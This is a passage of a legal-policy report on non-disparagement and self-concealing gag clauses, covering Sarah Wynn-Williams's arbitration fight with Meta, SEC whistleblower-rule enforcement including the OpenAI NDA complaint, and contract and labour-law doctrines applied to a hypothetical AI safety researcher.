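### What counted as promotion

At the end of March 2025 Gowen refused to lift the order. According to Wynn-Williams, he suggested that the order barred even informal talks with American and European legislators, who might repeat her claims in public. She testified to a Senate subcommittee nine days later. The two sides then paused the arbitration to try mediation.

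Almost everything known about the next stage comes from her complaint, which gives her side. In March 2026 Meta asked the arbitrator handling the full case to penalise her for speaking at British events about digital warfare and AI. She says she did not mention Meta or the book at any of them. Meta objected that other people had mentioned the book or held up a copy, and that organisers had used it in publicity. It asked for $1,500 per violation, its lawyers' fees and whatever she had earned from the events. In the main case, it was already seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement.

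The arbitrator postponed a decision but warned her in April that she would probably be in breach if she appeared at an event where she should know that the book was on sale, or that her presence would encourage people to buy it. Her lawyers objected that airports and grocery shops also sell the book and asked him to be more precise, but he declined.

This left her unsure what to do about the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales where she was due to discuss technology policy on 31 May with Cadwalladr and the law professor Tim Wu. Wynn-Williams's lawyers sent the festival a letter, which Cadwalladr later published, asking it to take the book off sale, and the organisers agreed. She sat on stage throughout the event without speaking. In June, Meta asked for more penalties, arguing that the other two speakers were its critics and that her silence had drawn attention to the book. It also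 wanted a list of her appearances in advance.

Meta has a point about the publicity, since an author who sits silent at a literary festival will make the news, and the audience gave Wynn-Williams a standing ovation. But if both speaking and sitting silently count as promotion, her only safe course was to stay away, and she feared that Meta would treat even a cancellation as promotion. The audience at Hay could interpret her silence correctly because they knew about the order. Had it been secret, they would have thought she had nothing to say.

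### The lawsuit

Wynn-Williams sued in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026, which put the dispute over penalties on a public docket. She wants the court to cancel the interim order and declare the arbitration and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a statement from her lawyers, says they also asked the judge to suspend the order while the case continues.

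Wynn-Williams argues, among other things, that the order is a prior restraint on speech, which the First Amendment almost never allows, and that the arbitrator therefore exceeded his powers. But the First Amendment limits the government, and an arbitrator is a private person whose authority comes from a contract. As a fallback, her lawyers ask the court to declare that no court may enforce the order, because a judge is part of the government.

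She also relies on an exception to the Federal Arbitration Act that Congress passed in 2022. It lets someone who alleges sexual harassment or assault take a related case to court, even if she had agreed in advance to arbitrate, and a judge decides whether the exception applies. Some courts have held that it frees the whole lawsuit, including claims about other things. (A bill in Congress would bar such clauses for AI whistleblowers as well.)

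The dates make it harder for Wynn-Williams to use the exception, which covers only agreements signed before the dispute arose, and only disputes or claims that arose on or after 3 March 2022. The harassment she alleges took place by 2017, and Facebook had already investigated Kaplan when she signed. Her position is stronger if the relevant dispute is Meta's attempt in 2025 to penalise her for writing about the harassment. Even then, Meta can reply that it was enforcing a promise not to criticise the company, and that much of the book is about other subjects, such as China and Myanmar.

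She also argues that Meta publicly gave up these clauses. In 2018 Facebook said it would stop forcing staff to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 she helped organise a shareholder resolution on the subject, and Meta's board responded that the company did not require "employment agreements that include non-disparagement clauses" preventing staff from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. The second statement describes what Meta required of staff in 2022, but doesn't promise to release anyone from an old severance agreement. Former OpenAI and Google staff have had to read their employers' assurances just as carefully.

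In July Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee had heard her testimony, wrote to Zuckerberg to protest (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). The two sides argued before the federal judge on 20 August. The arbitrator had scheduled his full hearing for October, but there is no public docket where an outsider could check whether it took place or how it ended. The order still bound her in late November.

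### The Orwell lecture

On 26 November 2026 Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and said that she could not discuss her own case. She spoke instead in general terms about contracts that silence people. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* quotes her describing a legal fight with a large company as "one person against a building full of lawyers".

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that she applied the argument to AI. She said parliaments, the press and the courts are all outside the companies, and added, "The people who know are on the inside." She argued that society relies for warnings on people whom technology companies have paid to keep quiet. She welcomed the British government's plans to restrict NDAs but wanted them to cover agreements already signed.

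Meta says the book contains several false claims and calls her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies. The dispute has been good publicity, but Wynn-Williams says she has turned down hundreds of invitations to talk about the book and lost paid work on unrelated subjects. The order has also made her cautious about things it may not cover. "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself," she wrote in a Guardian essay that Wilkins quotes.

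### How much arbitration the public can count

Wynn-Williams's case is unusual because she is well known and both sides had reasons to publicise parts of it. The best public record of ordinary cases comes from a California law, section 1281.96 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It requires arbitration providers to publish data every quarter on their consumer cases, including employment cases in which the employee had to accept an arbitration clause. Each entry names the company and the arbitrator, and gives the type of dispute, the dates, the sum claimed, the outcome, any award, the fees and how often the company has used that provider before.

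The entries leave out the consumer's name, the facts of the dispute and the arbitrator's reasons. If a provider listed a case like Wynn-Williams's, a reader would see an employment dispute with Meta but would not learn that it was about a book.

Alexander Colvin, a labour scholar at Cornell University, used the AAA's entries for 2003 to 2007 and found that employees won about 21 per cent of the cases that ended in an award. They did worse against employers who had been through arbitration before.

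The data don't include claims that nobody filed. Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, estimated their number in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018). She started with Colvin's survey finding that arbitration clauses covered roughly 60 million American workers. If those workers filed claims as often as workers who can go to court, she estimated, they would bring 206,000 to 468,000 a year, which is 35 to 80 times the number that arbitrators received. On those figures, 97 to 99 per cent of the expected claims are never filed. Her estimate of expected claims spans a wide range largely because nobody knows how many employment suits the state courts handle.

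Not every missing claim was abandoned, since some employers settle complaints internally before anybody files, and those settlements aren't counted. The comparison with courts may also be unfair. Samuel Estreicher, a colleague of Estlund's who defends employment arbitration, has long argued that courts mainly serve well-paid employees, because lawyers seldom take small claims. Arbitration clauses are especially common in low-paid work, so many of the workers they cover might never have sued. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but even if the true filing rate were only a tenth of the one Estlund used, some 70 to 90 per cent of the expected claims would still be missing.

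### Arbitration at AI developers

Large AI developers differ in whether they require users to arbitrate disputes. In 2025 OpenAI's American consumer terms required arbitration for most disputes, though new users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. The general consumer terms of Anthropic, Google and Meta sent disputes to courts in California, and those of xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, sent them to courts in Texas. A lawsuit under any of these four companies' terms would normally appear on a court docket.

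A company doesn't have to invoke an arbitration clause. The families suing OpenAI over deaths are doing so in open court in San Francisco. A company can also lose the right to arbitrate by waiting too long. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics* reports that, in a case over inflated audience figures, a federal judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause in Meta's contract with advertisers because Meta had fought in court for seven years before raising it.

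Employment terms are harder to check, because companies rarely publish them. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers included an arbitration clause alongside the ban on criticism, so a former employee who wanted to challenge the ban might have had to do so in private. Google stopped requiring its own staff to arbitrate disputes in 2019, after thousands walked out over its handling of sexual harassment. Meta gave up forced arbitration only for harassment claims and still tries to use it for others. In January 2026 a California judge refused to let Meta move a former engineer's discrimination suit into arbitration (Kim, 2026, *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers*). If Meta had won, the original complaint would have stayed on the public docket, but the evidence and outcome would probably have remained private.

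## How the US securities regulator finds and punishes gag clauses

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, has had a rule since 2011 against anything that keeps people from reporting to it. An arbitrator could order Sarah Wynn-Williams to stop promoting her book, but no private contract can lawfully stop her from telling the SEC that Meta may have misled its investors. The SEC has used the rule to fine companies for the wording of their contracts, including contracts whose existence the signatories had promised to hide.

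### What the rule forbids

The rule protects a reward scheme. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who volunteers original information to the SEC can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the agency collects if the case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

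Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule's text, in *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* on eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), gives the example of enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The only exception covers confidences between lawyers and their clients. Under a second paragraph, the staff may talk to an employee who has approached them, and they don't have to ask the company's lawyers first.

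"No person" covers private companies as well as listed ones. Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?*, a law firm's commentary on the rule's breadth, points out that the SEC does not have to show that a company intended to silence anyone. In the SEC's view, a company can break the rule just by giving someone the clause to sign. Under a narrower reading, the SEC could hardly bring a case, because an employee who reads a ban and decides to keep quiet leaves no evidence of having had anything to report.

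### The cases

The SEC brought its first gag-clause case in April 2015, against the Houston engineering firm KBR. When KBR investigated possible misconduct, it had witnesses sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. Some of these investigations concerned possible securities violations, so an employee who wanted to go to the SEC had to ask the company first. The SEC (2015) knew of no one KBR had stopped from reporting, but found that the statement could discourage people from doing so. KBR paid $130,000 and added wording that let staff report to federal agencies without permission.

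Eight years later the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over terms closer to OpenAI's. To collect deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees had to sign a statement that they had made no complaint to any government agency. New employees also promised not to give outsiders confidential information, which the firm defined to include almost anything that could damage it. In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that they were free to talk to regulators. The SEC (2023) still found a violation, because the firm did not add that assurance to its employment agreements until 2019, or to its releases until 2023, after the investigation had begun. Other companies, including OpenAI and Google, have answered complaints about their contracts with an email or a public statement. D. E. Shaw's case suggests that this isn't enough for the SEC.

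In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid $18 million over a self-concealing restriction on its customers. From 2020 to 2023 it regularly asked clients to sign a release if it had paid or credited them more than $1,000. The release required them to keep secret the facts behind the payment, everything about the account and "the existence or terms of this Agreement". Hundreds of clients were affected, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it themselves. That exception did little to help, since the SEC had no reason to question a client whose complaint it had never heard. The case was the first over a firm's standard settlements with retail investors, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements*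 (2024).

The SEC also applies the rule to contracts that allow reporting but take away the reward. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska, let departing employees take part in government investigations but had them give up any award. The law firm Willkie counts 22 such agreements. Monolith paid $225,000 in September 2023. The SEC (2023) gave Monolith credit, in setting that sum, for telling the former employees they could still collect awards.

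On 9 September 2024 the SEC settled with seven listed companies for a total of more than $3 million. Acadia Healthcare paid the most, $1,386,000, according to ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*. These companies, too, had required employees to waive awards, among other things. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC has brought such cases without any evidence that a company enforced its clause or that the clause discouraged anyone. The SEC stressed at the time that its investigation was continuing, according to another law firm, Covington (2024).

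The cases over waived whistleblower awards stretch the rule furthest. The SEC reasons that Congress created the awards to encourage people to report, so a company that removes them discourages reports. But someone who has waived an award can still report to the SEC. In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop asked whether the agency had gone beyond its powers. The question is reasonable, though the money clearly matters to someone who may lose her career by reporting.

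A contract can break the rule even if it expressly allows reporting. The investment firm Two Sigma required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaints, although the same agreement allowed them to report violations to any agency. The SEC rejected this carve-out in January 2025 because it covered only future reports, according to the National Law Review. An employee who had already complained would have had to lie or reveal her complaint to collect her severance. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, reports that nearly 300 people had to make the statement and that two related advisers paid $90 million. That settlement also covered the advisers' failure to fix weaknesses in their investment models, so the sum is a poor guide to the penalty for a gag clause alone.

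### How the SEC learns of a secret clause

The SEC needs little evidence beyond the contract, so a single tip with the document attached may be enough to start a case. The KBR case came from a whistleblower, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by the whistleblower's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. A signatory can send the SEC a contract she has promised never to mention, because a company that tried to hold her to that promise would be breaking the rule. She can send it anonymously through a lawyer.

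She does have to know that the rule exists. The SEC's published orders help because they often quote the offending clause, so anyone who has signed something similar at another company can compare the two. The SEC may still take a while to look at her tip. It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them.

The SEC can also ask for contracts without waiting for a tip. Its examiners inspect investment advisers and brokers, and in October 2016 they announced that they were reading those firms' employment and severance agreements for violations of the rule. Templates are especially useful because they show what a whole group of employees probably signed. Littler, an employment law firm, describes similar reviews of NDAs at listed companies. AI developers are not normally registered as advisers or brokers, so these examiners don't inspect them. SEC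 investigators could still demand their contracts, but they would first need a reason to look.

Public filings are another source. Listed companies must publish their important contracts, which often include severance agreements with senior executives. Anyone can search these contracts in the database that Koreeda and Manning used for their collection of NDAs. In July 2026 OpenAI was still private but planned to sell shares to the public. A coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations had asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI disclosed its governance risks, according to the coalition's commentary in Fortune (2026). A listing would probably reveal the exit terms of OpenAI's top executives, but the standard exit papers for researchers could well stay unpublished.

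After finding one bad contract, the SEC can use the company to reach everyone else who signed it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, KBR agreed to contact employees who had signed its statement since August 2011, tell them about the SEC's order and explain that they didn't need permission to approach the government. The company knows who signed, so its notice can reach people journalists and regulators couldn't identify. If the term is self-concealing, those people also learn from the notice that colleagues signed the same thing. BCLP, another law firm, suggests that companies consider writing to past signatories on their own initiative, because the SEC can bring a case over years-old agreements.

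### The complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024 Stephen Kohn, a lawyer whose firm had worked on the KBR case, wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. Kohn represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, and his letter was about a formal complaint they had recently filed against OpenAI. The Washington Post first reported the letter, and Senator Charles Grassley's office then gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

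Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four allegations against OpenAI. Its non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities, and they had to waive whistleblower awards. They also had to keep confidential agreements that themselves broke securities law.

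This last allegation concerns self-concealment directly, and the letter cited J.P. Morgan's release as the precedent. The SEC had already punished KBR for requiring consent and Monolith for taking away awards. If OpenAI's contracts matched the letter's description, the case against them was strong. But the contracts that the whistleblowers attached to their complaint are not public, so outsiders can't check which terms each one contained.

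The letter asked for an immediate investigation, Shah reported for Reuters in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers wanted OpenAI to hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a nondisclosure clause, pay a fine for "each improper agreement", and notify all past and current employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC in confidence. With every contract, the SEC could have established how many people had signed and who was still bound, which could only be estimated from the list of former OpenAI staff.

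Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, raised the matter with Sam Altman on 1 August. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. The number of employee requests would have been hard to interpret, since zero could mean that staff didn't need permission or that they were afraid to ask. He wanted answers by 15 August.

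An OpenAI spokesperson responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. She told the Press Herald (2024) that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May" and had since updated its documents. But OpenAI's announcement in May had made an exception for people with mutual agreements. Like D. E. Shaw's email, the whistleblower policy was not a complete answer.

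The SEC has announced no action over the complaint. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC investigates in private and often closes cases without telling the public. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act until 2029 over exit papers signed in spring 2024.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and much of what worries AI researchers doesn't involve such violations. A researcher may well have a securities complaint if a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, but she probably doesn't if the model is dangerous and the developer has made no such claim.

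She also gains no right to warn the public. A company can satisfy the SEC by adding a sentence that allows reports to government agencies and leaving the SEC's promise of awards intact. The ban on criticism and the secrecy clause can still cover what she tells anyone else, so the contract would remain self-concealing.

A whistleblower who goes to the press before the SEC may also lose an award. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a suspected foreign bribery scheme. He did not give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

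Signatories can't enforce the rule themselves because it gives private individuals no right to sue, LexBlog notes. They depend on the SEC, and companies usually settle before a judge can examine the SEC's reading of the rule. At least one case has led to a court ruling, although Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) states that every such case has ended in a settlement. A federal court in New York found that Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, had broken the rule with agreements that barred investors from contacting the SEC, Mondaq reports. The company had tried to enforce those agreements, so the ruling leaves open whether an unenforced clause also breaks the rule.

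### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

After the Two Sigma case in January 2025, the SEC announced no settlement under the rule for sixteen months. During that time, Paul Atkins replaced Gensler as chair. The first case under the rule in his tenure was a modest one against the shoe retailer Foot Locker (Debevoise, *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker*, 2026).

Foot Locker used the clause in about 148 separation agreements between 2020 and 2024. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) quotes it in full. Former employees could take part in investigations by the SEC and other agencies, but gave up "any award of monetary or other benefits" that might result. The clause also mentions the federal agency that handles job discrimination, so the drafters may have had discrimination claims in mind. Employees can usually waive a personal payout from those claims. The SEC was not aware of anyone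 the clause had deterred. Foot Locker had started removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some templates. The company paid $148,000, and the order did not require it to notify the people who had signed.

Four days before that order, the SEC abandoned a gag rule of its own. For decades, companies that wanted to settle without admitting the SEC's findings had to agree not to deny them publicly. Foot Locker made no such promise, according to Debevoise, so it remains free to say that the SEC was wrong.

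Companies have less reason to fear the SEC than they did in 2024. In November 2026, Hodgkins wrote in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that SEC enforcement had fallen drastically because the agency now puts fraud ahead of technical violations. An unenforced gag clause in an old template is likely to be a low priority.

The fines have fallen too. Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement, compared with about $10,000 at Monolith and $25,000 for each release at D. E. Shaw, whose penalty also covered its employment contracts. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* argues that the SEC should treat every contract as a separate violation and charge at least $510,962 for each. Foot Locker would then have owed about $76 million, which seems excessive for a clause it never enforced. But $1,000 per agreement would matter little to a large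 AI developer. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for 500 exit agreements when it was worth about $80 billion.

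## Which legal doctrines make a hidden restriction unenforceable

The SEC's rule lets a gagged employee report possible securities violations, but only to the SEC. Contract law, labour law and recent AI statutes determine what she may tell anyone else. Few of these laws cover both the ban on criticism and the clause that hides it.

In an invented case, a researcher in San Francisco tests models for dangerous abilities at a large AI developer. When she resigns, the company sends her a document headed "General Release". In it she promises never to criticise the company or reveal the promise or the document. California law applies. In the severance version of the deal she gets $60,000 in return, and in the equity version she only gets to keep $1 million of shares that have already vested. She signs. A year later she wants to say publicly that the company skipped a safety test it had promised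 to run, and that she has signed a ban on criticism.

### Public policy

Courts normally enforce a promise without asking whether it is good for people outside the contract. The main exception is the public-policy doctrine. American judges often use the test in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an unofficial but influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 178, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against the term "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

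The judge weighs several factors in the company's favour, namely what the parties were entitled to expect, what either would forfeit if the term were not enforced, and any special public interest in enforcing it. The factors against the company are how firmly statutes and earlier decisions support the policy, whether refusing enforcement would further that policy, and how serious and deliberate any misconduct was and how directly it is connected to the term. Because of the word "clearly", the company should win a close case.

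In *Cariveau v. Halferty*, California's best-known decision on secrecy, an appeal judge, Marchiano (2000), upheld a trial court's refusal to enforce a confidentiality clause between an investor and a sales agent. Baker recounts in *Court Strikes Confidentiality Provision in Customer Settlement Agreement* that the agent had made questionable recommendations and agreed to repay the investor's losses with interest in return for silence. According to quotations from the case on Trellis, the clause covered "any administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency", and the agent admitted that she wanted to keep her employer and the brokers' self-regulatory body from learning about her improper sales.

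The researcher could rely on *Cariveau* if she reported the skipped test to a regulator. The case would help her less if she went to a newspaper, because the agent in *Cariveau* had a duty to report the hidden facts to her employer and the regulator. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeal court protected a disclosure to a private party. A surveying firm had promised to keep its findings secret, discovered that its client's well ran under neighbouring land, and told someone with rights in that land. The client sued for breach of contract and lost, because the court would not enforce a contract that might conceal a crime. The researcher's situation differs because a skipped test is seldom a crime and the public at large is not an identifiable victim.

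California courts have also enforced secrecy on matters of public interest. In a 2009 case, a former senior official of San Bernardino County sued the county for talking about the events behind her severance agreement (KMTG). The trial court held the secrecy clause void, but the appeals court reversed. The county had a duty to disclose the agreement, but not the circumstances that led to it, according to FindLaw's *Sanchez v. County of San Bernadino* (2009). A private AI developer has no general duty to publish its severance agreements, so even the ruling on disclosure would not help the researcher.

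Garfield (1998) argued in *Promises of Silence* that courts should refuse to enforce a contract of silence whenever the public interest in the information outweighs any legitimate interest in the contract. He put contracts that protect trade secrets at one extreme and contracts that conceal crimes at the other, and wanted judges to weigh the contracts in between case by case. He conceded that courts had the power to do this but had not used it to protect speech. He cited a 1996 survey that found no reported case in which a court had refused to enforce an employee's promise of secrecy on the ground that the employer had no legitimate interest in hiding something of public concern.

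In 2021 a federal judge in New York invalidated the secrecy and non-disparagement terms that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had required a staff member, Jessica Denson, to sign. The terms had no end date and were so broad and vague that she could hardly have known what they covered. Two years later the campaign settled a class action by releasing its other 2016 staff from theirs. The researcher's promise is also lifelong, but a court could distinguish it because it covers one company, while Denson's extended to Trump's relatives and businesses.

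The First Amendment's rule against prior restraint is unlikely to help her, even though a court enforcing a contract is part of the government. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a case about newspapers that had named a confidential source, the Supreme Court held that ordinary law on keeping promises applies to speakers too. The court in the San Bernardino case added that the county had waived any First Amendment right by signing.

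Public policy probably frees the researcher to tell a regulator about the test. Whether it also frees her to tell the public is uncertain, but her chances improve if the danger is specific and the company broke the law. The secrecy clause looks weaker than the ban, because the company could keep the payment private without hiding the ban. Courts apply Section 178 to each term separately, so a judge could strike out the secrecy clause and keep the ban. No well-known contract case has been decided on that distinction.

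### Whether she agreed to it

She could also argue that she never made a valid contract. These defences apply to every kind of contract, but Garfield observed that judges sometimes stretch them to avoid enforcing a promise of silence they find offensive.

The heading "General Release" is misleading, but people who sign a document are normally bound by what they could have read in it. Section 211 of the Restatement makes an exception for standard forms if the drafter had reason to believe the signer would have refused to sign if she had known about a particular term. Courts apply it mostly to insurance policies and other small print. A researcher who had several days to read a short document in plain English would probably fail with this argument, unless someone at the company had told her the document only waived claims.

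Lack of consideration is a better argument, at least in the equity version. A promise binds only if the other side gives something for it, and under California's Civil Code that cannot be something the person making the promise was already entitled to. The $60,000 clearly qualifies, but the shares are more doubtful. If the company's own rules let her keep them in return for a general release, giving up her claims satisfies that condition, and she gets nothing more for promising silence. The company would answer that it could choose the form of the release, or that signing secured her a place in future share sales. OpenAI's incorporation papers gave it wide discretion over such sales, so the second answer would not be frivolous.

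In the equity version, the researcher could also raise the defence of economic duress. Under California law, the company must have done something wrongful and coercive enough that a reasonably prudent person with no reasonable alternative would have given in. In the leading case, *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer owed an excavation firm about $72,000 and offered it $50,000, take it or leave it. The firm was close to ruin, so it took the money and signed a release, which the court refused to enforce. Threatening to cancel shares that someone has already earned resembles withholding a debt. The company would point out that the researcher could have hired a lawyer and sued, and that Daniel Kokotajlo did refuse, with nearly $2 million at stake according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In the severance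 version she has almost no case, because losing an optional payment leaves her no worse off than before it was offered.

Duress makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands until the victim cancels it. If she keeps the benefits and does nothing for long enough, a court may decide she has accepted the contract. A self-concealing restriction makes this delay more likely because she can't discuss it with colleagues who might have told her they had grounds to object.

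Unconscionability is a defence against contracts that are unfair both in how they were made and in what they require. The California Supreme Court explained in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), a case about an employer's arbitration agreement, that more of one kind of unfairness can make up for less of the other. A seven-day deadline, a misleading title and a threat to earned pay would all count as unfair procedure. Unlimited damages and a one-sided lifelong promise would count as unfair terms. The equity version might well be unconscionable. The severance version probably would not be, because the researcher could have refused to sign and still received everything she was owed.

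These defences have an unusual advantage, because if the whole agreement fails, the secrecy clause fails with it and she can speak to anyone. But she normally has to give back what she received, so she may not want to use them if she has already spent the $60,000.

### Labour law

American labour law comes closest to directly banning self-concealing severance terms, though the ban may not last. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay and working conditions. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that it also covers non-supervisory staff in workplaces without a union. An employer breaks the Act if its conduct reasonably tends to interfere with those rights, regardless of its motive or whether the interference succeeds.

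In June 2020 a Michigan hospital permanently laid off 11 employees and offered them severance if they kept the agreement's terms confidential and made no statement that could harm the hospital's image. All 11 signed. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act, had held that year that such an offer was lawful unless the employer had also coerced staff in some other way. The Board overruled that approach in *McLaren Macomb* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023), with Kaplan dissenting on the point, and held that merely offering an agreement with terms this broad is illegal. The majority objected that the secrecy clause would stop a signatory from disclosing "even the existence of an unlawful provision".

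The hospital's clause, much like OpenAI's, covered only the "terms" of the agreement. A clause in a more recent case also covered the agreement's existence. Leena Mammen, a doctor at a North Carolina radiology practice, left in 2023 still owing $25,000 of her signing bonus. The practice offered to forgive the debt if she waived various employment rights, promised not to disparage it and kept secret "the fact or contents of this Agreement". She never replied, but Giannasi (2026), in *Valley Radiology, P.A*, a decision by one of the Board's administrative judges, found that the offer alone broke the law. He ordered the practice to offer her a version without the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses and to display a notice about the violation at work for 60 days. Other staff can learn from the notice what the practice had been offering, a disclosure that no contract doctrine would require.

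These cases could help a researcher where *Cariveau* doesn't. Severance terms are closely tied to employment, and the Board in *McLaren Macomb* accepted that Section 7 can protect statements to newspapers and on social media. If she told a reporter that the company was making her and her colleagues sign secret bans, she would have a good argument that the Act protected her. Her argument would be weaker if she told the reporter about the skipped test, because that warning, like most warnings about AI, is about other people's safety. In 2004 the Board held that two nurses who reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline had no protection, because they were worried about the residents and not their own working conditions.

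The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement in exercising powers such as directing, assigning, disciplining or hiring others. A researcher who only runs experiments would be covered, but one who leads a team probably would not. The exclusion leaves many of the people who know most about a company's decisions unprotected by the Act, such as the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team.

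The Board's decision could still be overturned. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit upheld the order against the hospital in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), but only because the hospital had also bypassed its employees' union. The judges left open whether an agreement's wording alone can violate the Act, and noted that courts no longer have to defer to the Board's reading of it.

The Board kept applying *McLaren Macomb* in 2026. In April it ruled against Prime Communications, a phone retailer whose non-disparagement term was expressly meant to be "as broad as possible" and whose staff could not discuss the agreement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). But in the same ruling the Board signalled that it might reconsider the precedent once it had a three-member majority, Thompson Coburn reported. The Senate confirmed a third Republican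 member in August (Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*).

Later that month, the Board's chief prosecutor, Carey (2026), listed *McLaren Macomb* in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* among the precedents she wanted to overturn, and named Valley Radiology as the case in which she had asked the Board to do it. A case about a clause that hides its own existence could therefore lead the Board to make such clauses lawful again. For now, her regional offices still have to apply existing law. The first precedent the new majority reversed, in late September, concerned how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

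The case for reversal is that a severance offer is voluntary, takes nothing from anyone who declines it, and lets both sides end a dispute privately. This fairly describes the severance version of the researcher's deal, but it doesn't address the majority's point that colleagues, who never received the money, also lose when she can't tell them about it.

California law protects some disclosures that federal labour law doesn't. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code forbids separation agreements that stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice. The section covers any conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful, whereas the federal Speak Out Act covers only sexual harassment and assault. It also doesn't limit whom she can tell, so it can cover disclosures to the press. If skipping the test broke the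 law, this section might be her strongest argument for speaking publicly, although the company would dispute whether that was an unlawful act "in the workplace".

### Trade secrets and the right to work

Even without a ban on criticism, the test results may be trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal. Employers that don't mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with staff can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees if they sue an employee under the Act.

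The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but does not expressly mention breach of contract. An employee may also have to prove that it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee carried boxes of documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the company's suit because nothing yet established which documents he had taken or what he meant to do with them. The immunity would help the researcher take evidence to an official, but it doesn't cover anything she tells the public. It also would not affect the secrecy clause, since a promise of silence is unlikely to count as a trade secret.

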